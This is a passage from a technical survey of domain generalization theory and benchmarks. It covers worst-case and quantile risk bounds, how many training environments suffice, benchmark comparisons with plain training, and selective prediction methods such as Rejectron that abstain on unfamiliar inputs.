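Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a broad range of expansion functions, there is a problem in which, among classifiers with a given variation $V$, the one with the lowest worst-case risk across the training environments has a gap of at least a constant times $s(V)$. The result does not cover other classifiers. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is useless but has no gap, because the labels are equally common in every environment. The lower bound measures variation with a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it does not exactly match the upper bounds.

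The theory gives developers a reason to prefer classifiers whose features vary little in training, but they cannot derive $s$ from it, because $s$ depends on environments they have not seen. Ye and colleagues concede that without the requirement $s(0) = 0$, nobody could predict whether a feature that is stable in training will change later. Developers have to use outside knowledge to justify both that requirement and the steepness of $s$.

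### When training shows only some directions of shift

If the training data are compatible with several causal models, a learner can consider all of them and prepare for the worst. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work this out for linear models. In each environment,

$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = w_*^\top X + \xi.$$

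The coefficients $w_*$ and the joint distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ are the same in every environment, and only the shift $A$ changes. The two noise terms can be correlated, because a hidden variable may affect both the inputs and the label. Ordinary regression then gives the wrong coefficients, but shifts in the inputs can help recover the true ones. When one input shifts, the resulting change in the label reveals that input's true coefficient.

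The data determine $w_*$ only along the directions in which the training environments differ. If new environments shift only in those directions, the worst-case risk of any predictor can be calculated from the training distributions. If they also shift in other directions, the worst-case risk has a range of possible values, one for each model that fits the data. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when the data narrow it to a range but don't determine it exactly.

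Kostin and colleagues take the top of this range as the measure of a predictor. They need to assume that $w_*$ has a length of at most some $C$, since otherwise the range may have no upper end. Let $w_S$ be the part of $w_*$ that the data determine. The unknown part can then have a length of up to $C_u = \sqrt{C^2 - \|w_S\|^2}$. For a linear predictor with weights $w$, the worst-case risk over all compatible models is

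$$\gamma'\big(C_u + \|w_U\|\big)^2 + \gamma\,(w_S - w)^\top M (w_S - w) + R^0(w).$$

Here $w_U$ is the part of $w$ in the new directions, $\gamma'$ limits the shifts in those directions, $\gamma M$ limits the shifts in familiar directions, and $R^0(w)$ is the risk in a training environment with no shift. The first term has this form because the unknown coefficients may point exactly opposite to the predictor's.

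Suppose there are two inputs, only the first shifts in training, and $C = 1$. If we learn from the data that the first coefficient is 0.6, the second must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Suppose also that the second input's shift in the new environment has a mean square of 2. If a predictor gives this input a weight of 0.5 because that reduced the training error, the first term is $2 \times 1.3^2 = 3.38$ in the worst case, compared with $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$ if the predictor gives it no weight.

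The lowest value that any linear predictor can achieve is the *minimax* risk. Once $\gamma'$ exceeds a threshold, it equals

$$\gamma' C_u^2 + \min_{w_U = 0}\big[\gamma\,(w_S - w)^\top M (w_S - w) + R^0(w)\big],$$

so the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions. Below the threshold, replacing the restricted minimum with a minimum over all $w$ gives a lower bound. The term $\gamma' C_u^2$ is the price of not having seen the new directions, and more data from the same environments cannot reduce it. By contrast, if all shifts are in familiar directions, the minimax risk levels off however large those shifts become.

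Under these formulas, the best method depends on whether there are shifts in new directions. Anchor regression, an established method, protects a linear predictor against larger versions of the shifts seen in training. It is optimal if there are no new directions, but in general it gives them some weight and can do much worse than the minimax risk when shifts in those directions are large. In simulations with new directions, Kostin and colleagues find that the errors of both anchor regression and ordinary least squares rise much faster than the error of a predictor designed for the worst compatible model.

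They also tested the methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each of 28 tasks was to predict the activity of one gene from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells that had one of the three genes knocked out. The test data mixed cells with the same knockout and cells with another of the three knocked out. When all test cells had the familiar knockout, anchor regression and a related method had the lowest errors. When a third or more had an unfamiliar one, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor did better than all of them. Its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar knockouts, and its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger. This is encouraging because genes may not follow the linear model. However, the unfamiliar knockouts still involved genes that the predictor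 used as inputs, and a shift in the hidden variables or the label would violate the assumptions.

### Bounds from a causal diagram

A developer who knows which mechanisms can change may not need a linear model. A causal diagram can mark the mechanisms that may differ between environments. In causal inference, a result is *transportable* if such a diagram and data from some environments are enough to calculate it for another. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) study cases where these give only a range, and aim to bound a quantity in the new environment, such as a classifier's highest possible risk.

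In one example, a classifier that uses only the direct causes of the label has a loss of 20% in every environment, while one that minimises the training risk could have an arbitrarily large risk in a new environment. A third classifier, which neither relies only on the causes nor minimises the training risk, is nearly optimal in every environment, so using only the causes is safe here but more cautious than necessary.

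*Transport* can fail even if the causal function never changes. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a case where the label is the same function of the input and some hidden variables in every environment, but the relation between input and label in the new environment cannot be calculated. Suppose a treatment cures exactly those patients who have a certain gene, and nobody recovers without treatment. In every hospital, 90% of patients have the gene. Doctors in the training hospital assign the treatment at random, so 90% of treated patients recover. Doctors in a new hospital might happen to treat only patients without the gene, and none of those treated would recover. The training data therefore cannot determine the recovery rate among treated patients in the new hospital.

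Assuming that some relations stay the same can bound a predictor's risk. A predictor that answers "cured" for every treated patient and "not cured" for everyone else errs only on treated patients without the gene. They make up at most 10% of all patients, whomever the doctors choose to treat, so the error rate is at most 10% in any hospital where those relations hold. The bound depends on the gene being equally common everywhere, which the training hospital's records cannot confirm.

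*Adapting, Fast and Slow* uses the same idea more generally. Its method finds a set of possible relations between input and label that must include the true one, and chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that set. This can give a useful predictor without data from the new environment. In the paper's example, this predictor has a clearly lower risk than one trained in the ordinary way on a small sample from the new environment, and the gap closes as the sample grows. If every mechanism in the new environment is new, the old environments don't help, and the learner has to rely on examples from the new one.

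## Treating unseen environments as random draws

A natural objection to worst-case risk is that, although anyone can define an environment that reverses a predictor's answers, data from real hospitals and wildlife cameras is not chosen to make a predictor fail. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that worst cases are unlikely in practice and that preparing for them makes predictors too cautious. They also call restrictions on the type of shift "often difficult to justify and impossible to test".

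Another approach is to assume that seen and unseen environments are independent draws from one probability distribution over environments, $\Pi$. For a wildlife classifier, $\Pi$ might be a distribution over camera sites, and for a diagnostic tool, a distribution over hospitals. Arjovsky complained that knowledge of which environments are likely seldom comes as a probability distribution, but here the developer only needs a sample from $\Pi$ and doesn't have to know $\Pi$ itself. The admissible set may still include disastrous environments. If they are common, some will probably appear in the sample, and if they are very rare, the developer will probably never encounter one.

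### The twentieth environment

Suppose a developer has finished a predictor and then measures its error rate at 19 new camera sites, drawn independently from $\Pi$. A 20th site comes from the same distribution. Nothing distinguishes the 20th site from the others except its place in the order, so each of the 20 has the same chance of having the highest error rate. At most one site can be strictly worse than all the rest. Therefore

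$$\Pr\Big[R^{e_{20}}(f) > \max_{i \le 19} R^{e_i}(f)\Big] \le \frac{1}{20}.$$

If a developer promises that the next site will be no worse than the worst of the 19, the chance of breaking that promise is at most 5%. With $E$ sites the chance is at most $1/(E+1)$, which is 1 in 5 for four sites and 1 in 100 for 99. This bound requires no assumption about how sites differ, so it covers changes in the labels as well as in the inputs.

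The bound does not depend on the number of photographs from each site. A million more photographs from the same 19 sites would make the estimates of their error rates more precise, but the chance that the 20th site has a higher error rate than all of them would still be up to 1 in 20.

This 5% is an average over the draw of the first 19 sites as well as the 20th, and an unlucky developer may draw 19 easy ones. With 19 sites, the developer can be only 62% confident that at most 5% of all sites are worse than the worst one measured. To be 95% confident, the developer needs 59 sites, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

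The argument also requires that the developer did not train on the 19 sites. Otherwise the predictor would have adapted to them and not to the 20th, which would break the symmetry. Nor does the argument apply if the new site comes from a different distribution. Spammers choose what they send, so new spam is not a random draw, and no sample of lung scans from before 2019 included a hospital in the COVID-19 epidemic. Independence can also fail in less obvious ways. Three hundred cameras in one national park are many draws of a site but only one draw of a park. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the approach of Eastwood and colleagues, suggests using knowledge of how environments depend on each other to relax the independence assumption. A developer who infers from past hospitals that the next one comes from the same distribution faces the regress objection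 again.

### Average risk and quantile risk

Usually developers want to use their environments to choose a predictor, not only to test one. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound for this case on the average risk over $\Pi$. With $E$ training environments, $m$ examples from each and a loss between 0 and 1, every predictor in the class satisfies, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

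$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \Pi}[R^e(f)] \le \hat R(f) + 2\mathcal{R}_{mE} + 2\mathcal{R}_{E} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mE}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2E}}.$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss, and $\mathcal{R}_{mE}$ and $\mathcal{R}_E$ measure how well the class can fit random noise on $mE$ and $E$ items. Two of the terms depend only on $E$, so more data from the same environments does not reduce them. At 95% confidence, the last term is 1.40 with ten environments, which exceeds the largest possible loss, and 0.14 with a thousand.

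Even an exact average can hide a severe failure in some environments, so Li and colleagues also bound the risk in most individual environments. They use Cantelli's inequality, which depends on the variance of the risk across environments. If the average error rate is 5% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, at least 95% of environments have an error rate of at most about 18%. The developer has to estimate the standard deviation, like the average, from a limited number of environments.

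Eastwood and colleagues aim at most environments directly. In *quantile risk minimisation*, the developer picks a probability $\alpha$ and looks for the predictor with the lowest risk $t$ such that

$$\Pr_{e \sim \Pi}\big[R^e(f) \le t\big] \ge \alpha.$$

For example, one predictor might err on 2% of inputs in 92% of environments and on 60% in the others, while another errs on 8% everywhere. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the method selects the first, since its risk is 2% in at least 90% of environments. At $\alpha = 0.95$ it selects the second. At $\alpha = 1$ the method minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring environments with probability zero under $\Pi$.

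The developer has only a few training risks from which to estimate the risk distribution. Eastwood and colleagues place a smooth bump on each observed risk and add the bumps together, so the estimate extends beyond the highest one. A high quantile then depends heavily on how much the training risks vary. For example, if the estimate is a normal curve, a predictor with a mean risk of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points has an estimated 95% quantile of 9.9%, slightly better than a predictor with a risk of 10% in every environment. Its 99% quantile is 12.0%, which is worse than the constant predictor's 10%. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method penalises variation more heavily, and under further conditions it recovers the causal predictor.

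The estimate is weakest in the tail. Ten environments contain hardly any information about the worst 1% of environments, so the estimate there depends largely on the shape and width of the bumps. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of choosing the width amount to different assumptions about how high the risk can be in unseen environments. They prove that the estimated quantile converges to the true one as environments and examples accumulate, but concede that a tight bound requires many environments. With only a few environments, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, but one can't interpret it as a probability.

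*Robust optimisation* can use the same assumption to choose its set of distributions. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) builds this set from the observed environments. With a chosen probability, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the expected loss in a new environment from $\Pi$. As the number of environments grows, the guarantee becomes exact even if the number of examples from each stays fixed. Unlike a radius for sampling error, this set gives a developer a margin that reflects differences between hospitals.

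### How many environments are enough

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) settles this up to logarithmic factors for a learner that wants an error rate below a threshold $\tau$ in almost every environment. Apart from random sampling, the paper assumes only that some rule in the hypothesis class has an error rate below $\tau - \mu$ in every environment, for some margin $\mu$. For example, the learner might accept an error rate of 30% when some rule achieves 20% everywhere. The learner picks the rule whose highest training risk across environments is lowest.

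The number of environments needed depends on a quantity called the *domain shattering dimension*. A hypothesis class shatters a set of environments if, however one divides the set into two groups, some rule in the class has an error rate below $\tau-\mu$ throughout the first group and above $\tau$ throughout the second. To shatter two hospitals, the class needs a rule that does well at both, a rule that does badly at both, and, for each hospital, a rule that does well there and badly at the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If $d$ is large, good results at some hospitals are poor evidence about the rest.

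With $E$ training environments and enough examples from each, Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of environments where the learner's rule exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d \log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}.$$

The dimension $d$ can be very small. If every rule in the class gives the same answers on all the inputs the environments produce, a learner gains nothing from further environments. Even with no restriction on how the environments differ, $d$ is at most of the order of $v\log(1/\mu)$, where $v$ is the ordinary VC dimension of the class. So a class that can be learned in one environment from enough examples can also be learned across random environments, given enough environments and a rule that does well in all of them.

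The proof that no learner can do much better also uses label reversal. Dwork and colleagues take $d$ environments that the class shatters and pair each with a mixture of a trivially easy environment and a label-reversed copy of the original. Coin tosses decide which member of each pair exists. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and $\mu$ is 0.1, every rule has an error rate of at least 22% in one member of each pair, but for any outcome of the tosses, some rule has an error rate below 20% in all the environments that exist. A learner that has seen neither member of a pair can only guess which one it will face, so to do well it must have seen most of the $d$ pairs.

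Pooling all the training data can fail here. Dwork and colleagues imagine one rule with an error rate of 30% in every environment and another with 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest. The second rule has the lower average, 25%, so plain training picks it, and it misses a threshold of 30% in half of all environments. Minimising the highest training risk avoids this. (It did not help in Arjovsky's Gaussian example, but the test environment there was hardly a typical draw from the distribution behind the training ones.)

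Much of the restriction on the family of environments comes from assuming that one rule does well in all of them. If two clients disagree about whether yaks are cows, and yaks are common in both clients' photographs, the family cannot include both, because any single rule would often be wrong for one of them.

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), drop this assumption and study how far a learner's average risk exceeds the lowest possible one. In their construction all environments share $m$ inputs, and biased coins decide how each environment labels them. Unlimited data from one environment reveal how its coins landed but not how they are biased. The learner has to find the label that is more common across environments, and for that it needs many tosses. Even with complete knowledge of each of $E$ training environments,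 the excess risk of any learner in the worst such case is at least

$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $h$ is a lower limit on the bias of the coins and $c$ is a constant. The result covers classes that can label the $m$ inputs in every way, with at least as many environments as the VC dimension. When the coins are nearly fair, halving the excess risk takes four times as many environments. Dwork and colleagues obtain a faster rate partly because they assume a rule that meets the threshold everywhere.

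Wang and colleagues also tested nine training methods on coloured digits, with between 2 and 192 training environments that differed in how often the colour matched the label. The best possible score was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong and the colour carried no information in the test environment. Plain training was right on 67.0% of test images after 4 environments, 72.8% after 12 and 74.4% after 192. Invariant risk minimisation rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. These results fit the theory, but the test was easy because the test environment lay in the middle of the range from which the training environments came.

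In a harsher version of the coloured digits, the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a third training environment where colour also usually matched the label left accuracy in the worst environment far below the median. The gap almost closed when colour usually disagreed with the label in the third environment. Three environments in which colour usually matches the label are not a random sample from a distribution in which the reverse is common.

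### Returning several labels

A predictor has an easier task if it may return several labels. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study predictors that can return a set of labels, such as "cow or yak". For each label, they compute how often the set leaves it out when it is correct, and they want the highest of these rates to stay below a limit in nearly every environment. Returning every label always achieves this but is useless, so the sets should also be small.

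Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on two or more features, the relevant dimension is infinite if the environments are unrestricted. However many training environments there are, some of these classifiers may do well in them but worse in new ones. This is consistent with the finite dimension that Dwork and colleagues find, because Dwork and colleagues use a margin $\mu$ and Tsibulsky and colleagues do not. The measure with a margin ignores classifiers whose error rate lies between $\tau - \mu$ and $\tau$, and the upper bound on its dimension, $v\log(1/\mu)$, grows to infinity as $\mu$ shrinks to zero.

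They restore a guarantee by restricting the environments after all. Suppose that within each label the features follow a Gaussian distribution, whose centre may be anywhere and whose shape is the same in every environment up to a change of scale. The number of training environments that suffices is then of the order of

$$\frac{k^2\,(d + \log(k/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $k$ labels, $d$ features and a share of at most $\varepsilon$ of environments where the predictor misses its target. With two labels, ten features and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is about 22,000 before counting an unspecified constant. Random sampling of environments therefore does not always replace a restriction on what they look like.

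### Plain training is hard to beat

Researchers have designed many training methods for unseen environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a test suite called DomainBed to compare nine of them under a common protocol on seven image collections, each covering several environments. Carefully tuned plain training on the pooled data did as well as the best methods known at the time. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), none of the algorithms beat it by more than 1% on average.

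The random-draw assumption offers an explanation for the DomainBed results. Li and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the gap between plain training and the best predictor in the class shrinks at the usual statistical rate as the number of environments grows. They conclude that a method said to do better should either have a provably faster rate or rest on specific assumptions about how the data arise. In 2026, *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* showed that, under some conditions, minimising the average training risk gives a nearly optimal error rate, up to a logarithmic factor, without any knowledge of how far the test environment is from the training ones. The paper gives this as the reason for the DomainBed results, and also derives a no-free-lunch theorem. A nearly optimal error rate can still be poor, because even the best possible learner does badly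 if the environments contain too little information.

Pooling data from different environments is not always optimal. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that there is a setting where the relation between inputs and labels changes and training that uses information about the environment does strictly better than pooling.

Newer experiments mostly agree with the 2020 result. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. They compared plain training with eight specialised methods, gave each the same search for good settings and chose those settings without using the test environment. The table gives average accuracy for four groups of tasks with more than one training environment:

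| Task | Plain training | Best specialised method | Training on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under different operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in speech, text and video | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

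Dong and colleagues call the gains over plain training marginal. That fits the sentiment tasks better than the motors, where the best method gains more than eight points. But the best method varies by task, and a developer could not have known which one to pick before seeing the test results. The method that came first in the kitchens came last on the motors, slightly below plain training.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) finds that no alternative training objective significantly beats plain training overall on smartphone data about people's movements. A more heavily tuned version of plain training came closest, but its gain of 0.8 percentage points in one of the two settings was not significant. Results are more mixed on PACS, a DomainBed collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain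 Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for plain training, 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 85.5% for Fishr, a method that aligns the training environments' gradients.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats plain training on all of DomainBed's real image collections. However, those results used validation data from the same distribution as the test environment, which a developer would not have for an unseen environment.

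### How bad real shifts are

A predictor in its own worst-case environment would be right on 0% of inputs. Plain training seldom does that badly on real collections. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports that plain training was right on 77.1% of sketches in PACS, between 37.6% and 57.9% of images at four wildlife camera sites, and 13.4% of quick drawings in DomainNet, which has several hundred kinds of object. These results support the objection that real environments are not chosen to make a predictor fail, but they also show that an ordinary change of style can leave a predictor wrong on most inputs.

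In the early 2020s, researchers plotted many models' accuracy in distribution against their accuracy out of distribution and found that the points often lay close to a rising line. This pattern, known as *accuracy on the line*, seemed to further support the objection. Many people concluded that shortcuts that help in training and hurt elsewhere must be rare, because models that did better in distribution also tended to do better out of distribution. Even so, models on the line may be much less accurate out of distribution than in distribution.

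Exceptions to the linear relation between accuracy in and out of distribution soon appeared. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped pattern instead when the data contained a misleading correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that on coloured digits and satellite images, models with higher accuracy in distribution had lower accuracy outside it. On the digits, this happened only when the training data contained wrong labels and the networks fitted those labels perfectly. With clean labels or early stopping, the two accuracies again rose together along a line.

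Two papers from 2025 question what the line showed. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, the popular test collections contain no shifts in which a misleading correlation does harm, although they are supposed to test for that. In the related paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen states that in a suitable test, the misleading correlation should reverse or become much weaker outside the training distribution. Test sets with such a reversal do not show a strong rising line.

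This requirement makes sense for testing whether a method resists shortcuts. But it admits only test sets where shortcuts fail, so the results cannot show how often shortcuts fail in practice.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is often a product of pooling many different kinds of example. Its search method, OODSelect, finds coherent subsets of existing test sets where the correlation breaks down. In a chest X-ray case described in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, despite high average performance there.

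A model can be less accurate than a rival for most patients and still be more accurate on average. Suppose three quarters of patients belong to one group, and a model is right on 80% of cases in that group and on all cases among the remaining patients. Its overall accuracy is 85%. A rival that is right on 84% of cases in both groups has a lower average but is more accurate for the larger group.

OODSelect searches for subsets where the line fails, so it works somewhat like the opponent who repeats a predictor's mistakes. Its subsets show that harmful mixtures of real patients exist, but not that any hospital receives one. Still, when a subset contains three quarters of the patients, the failure is not confined to a few unusual cases.

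### Does success on one shift predict success on another?

If environments were draws from one distribution, a predictor that did well on one shifted test set should tend to do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with seven language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, of 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged how the meanings of two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. The researchers trained each model on up to 128 examples from one of two collections and measured its accuracy on eight collections at many points during training.

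Accuracy on different test sets can rise together just because a model is improving in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the model's accuracy on its own collection at the same moment, then correlated the residuals for different test sets. A positive correlation means that a model that does better than predicted on one test set also tends to do better than predicted on the other.

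The correlations showed no overall pattern. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size. Accuracy also varied across test sets and models. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI collection, scored 86.0% on MNLI, a similar collection, and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored higher than OPT on SNLI itself (98.0% against 96.1%) and on PAWS (69.6%), but lower on a collection of science questions (60.7% against 76.8%).

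The study covers one task and two model families, and the models may have seen some of the test sets before. Even so, it gives reason not to treat a single shifted test set as a sample of shifts in general. Researchers built two of the test sets, HANS and ANLI, to expose weaknesses in earlier models. These two are closer to an adversary's choice than to a random draw, so a low score on them may overstate the problems ordinary users would have.

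Models trained on large parts of the web raise the opposite problem. As Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, their training data cover so many styles that they may include the supposedly unseen one. If a model has already learned from millions of sketches, a high score on sketches is no evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar environments.

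### What a benchmark score supports

The makers of PACS chose its four picture styles rather than drawing them at random from all the styles a user might supply. A good score therefore supports a claim about shifts like the ones they thought of. How far that claim extends to a fifth style depends on how similar that style is to the original four, which the score does not measure.

Even if the styles are random draws, there are too few of them. Developers usually train a predictor on three styles and test it on the fourth. That gives only one new environment, and by the symmetry argument the chance that the next one is worse can be as high as 1 in 2. Wang and colleagues counted at most six training environments in any DomainBed collection. A newer suite, WILDS, has larger collections, including one with pictures from 323 wildlife cameras. A developer could train on 264 of these and test on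 the other 59, which is enough for 95% confidence that at most one site in twenty is worse than the worst of the 59. This bound applies only to sites drawn in the same way as those cameras, and it does not limit how badly the predictor could do at the sites within that 5%.

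## Declining to answer and testing the incoming data

Some theorems guarantee few wrong answers on test inputs from any distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues proved one in 2020, and it is consistent with the impossibility results because it changes the problem in three ways. The predictor may decline to answer, and the learner sees a sample of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which inputs to decline. The correct labels also come from one fixed rule in a known hypothesis class, both in training and in the test.

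The guarantee needs all three changes. A learner that has never seen a labelled yak can only guess when shown one, unless it is allowed to decline. It cannot notice that someone keeps submitting an input the predictor gets wrong unless it sees the test inputs. If the correct labels could change, an environment could still make every answer the predictor gives wrong.

### Limiting wrong answers and refusals together

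A selective predictor consists of a rule $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it answers. Let $f$ be the correct rule. Goldwasser and colleagues measure wrong answers on test data and refusals on data like the training data:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)], \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

The learner must ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

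$$\mathrm{err}_Q + \mathrm{rej}_P \le \varepsilon$$

for every $P$, every $Q$ and every correct rule in the class. They call this *PQ learning*. Either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero, by refusing everything or by answering everything.

The error rate $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is a share of all test inputs, including those the predictor refuses. If $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is 1% and the predictor refuses 98% of the inputs, half of its answers are wrong.

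### Rejectron on intervals

The algorithm that achieves this guarantee is called Rejectron. Suppose that the inputs are numbers, and that the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. The learner has 1,000 training numbers, all with the label 0, and 1,000 unlabelled test numbers. Of the test numbers, 300 lie in the gap between two neighbouring training numbers. Rejectron proceeds as follows, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.05:

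1. Choose a rule $h$ with the fewest training errors. Here $h$ can be "always 0".
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet refused. This is an interval that fills the crowded gap, and it disagrees with $h$ on 30% of the test inputs.
3. If that share is at most $\varepsilon$, stop. Otherwise, refuse every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and go back to step 2.

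After one round, the predictor gives no answer for numbers in the crowded gap. Suppose no other gap contains more than eight test numbers. In the second round, the best candidate disagrees with $h$ on at most 0.8% of the test inputs, so the algorithm stops. The correct interval contains no training number, so it lies within a single gap. If it lies in the crowded gap, the predictor makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the predictor is wrong on at most eight of the 1,000 test numbers.

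If some training numbers have the label 1, the rules that fit the data disagree on fewer inputs. Suppose these numbers run from 3 to 7 and the nearest numbers with the label 0 are 2.8 and 7.1. The rules then disagree only between 2.8 and 3 and between 7 and 7.1, so Rejectron refuses inputs only in those two gaps, and only if enough test numbers fall there.

The general proof is similar. The correct rule fits the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate differs from $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so $h$ is wrong on at most that share. If an opponent repeats an input that $h$ gets wrong, the correct rule differs from $h$ on many test inputs, and the predictor ends up refusing the repeated input. The predictor refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test sample in each round, so there are at most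 $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

Refusals on training-like data are rare because the refused region contains no training example. If $n$ random draws from $P$ all miss a region defined by a few simple rules, that region probably has a low probability under $P$. How low depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, $d$ is 2, because no interval can contain the smallest and largest of three numbers without also containing the middle one.

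Up to logarithmic factors, $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is at most of order $d/(n\varepsilon)$, so a lower $\varepsilon$ means fewer wrong answers and more refusals. Setting $\varepsilon$ to about $\sqrt{d/n}$ balances the two. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{err}_Q \le 2\varepsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{rej}_P \le \varepsilon^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

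$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, at 95% confidence, 10,000 examples of each kind limit wrong answers to 26% and refusals to 13%. A million of each lower these limits to 3.1% and 1.5%.

### Why the square root is unavoidable

When the training and test distributions are the same and some rule in the class is perfect, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly as $d/n$. Quadrupling the data then reduces the error bound to about a quarter, but it only halves Rejectron's bound. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can achieve a better rate than $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

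A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a problem is easy except for 100 rare inputs, each with a probability of 1/10,000 in training and 1/100 in the test. The learner knows that at most one of them has the label 1. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 of the rare inputs have not appeared, and those that have appeared may all have the label 0. If the learner refuses to answer on all 37, it refuses about 0.37% of training-like data. If it answers on any one of them, it risks a 1% error rate in the test, because that input may be the exception. With four times as many examples and 200 rare inputs, each with a probability of 1/40,000 in training and 1/200 in the test, both rates are about half as large. More test inputs don't help, because the learner already knows how often each input occurs.

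Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by pricing refusals instead of limiting them. A wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs a fixed amount $\alpha$. For each possible choice of refusals, their method considers the highest cost on the test inputs under any rule that fits the training data, and it picks the choice for which this is lowest. The expected cost is at most

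$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

This comes to 0.016 for intervals when $\alpha = 0.1$, the total variation distance is 0.1 and there are 10,000 examples of each kind. The lower bound does not apply because the method does not separately limit refusals on training-like data. The result holds only on average over samples, and a high-probability bound needs an extra term of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$.

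### Refusals on the test data

Refusals are counted on training-like data, even though users care about the test data, because no useful limit on test refusals can hold for every $Q$. For example, if every test photograph shows a yak and the training data do not determine how to label yaks, a predictor that avoids mistakes has to refuse them all.

A limit is possible if the distributions are close. Like the error rate earlier, the refusal rate is the probability of an event, so it can rise by at most the total variation distance:

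$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the predictor refuses 1% of training-like inputs and the distance is 0.05, it refuses at most 6% of test inputs. If the supports do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the predictor could refuse every test input without violating the bound.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose that half of the training photographs show cows and the test set contains only those photographs. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the bound allows a refusal rate of 51%. But no photograph is more than twice as frequent in the test set as in training, so the true refusal rate is at most 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that the share of test inputs that the predictor refuses and that are at most $\Lambda$ times as frequent under $Q$ as under $P$ is at most $\Lambda\,\mathrm{rej}_P$.

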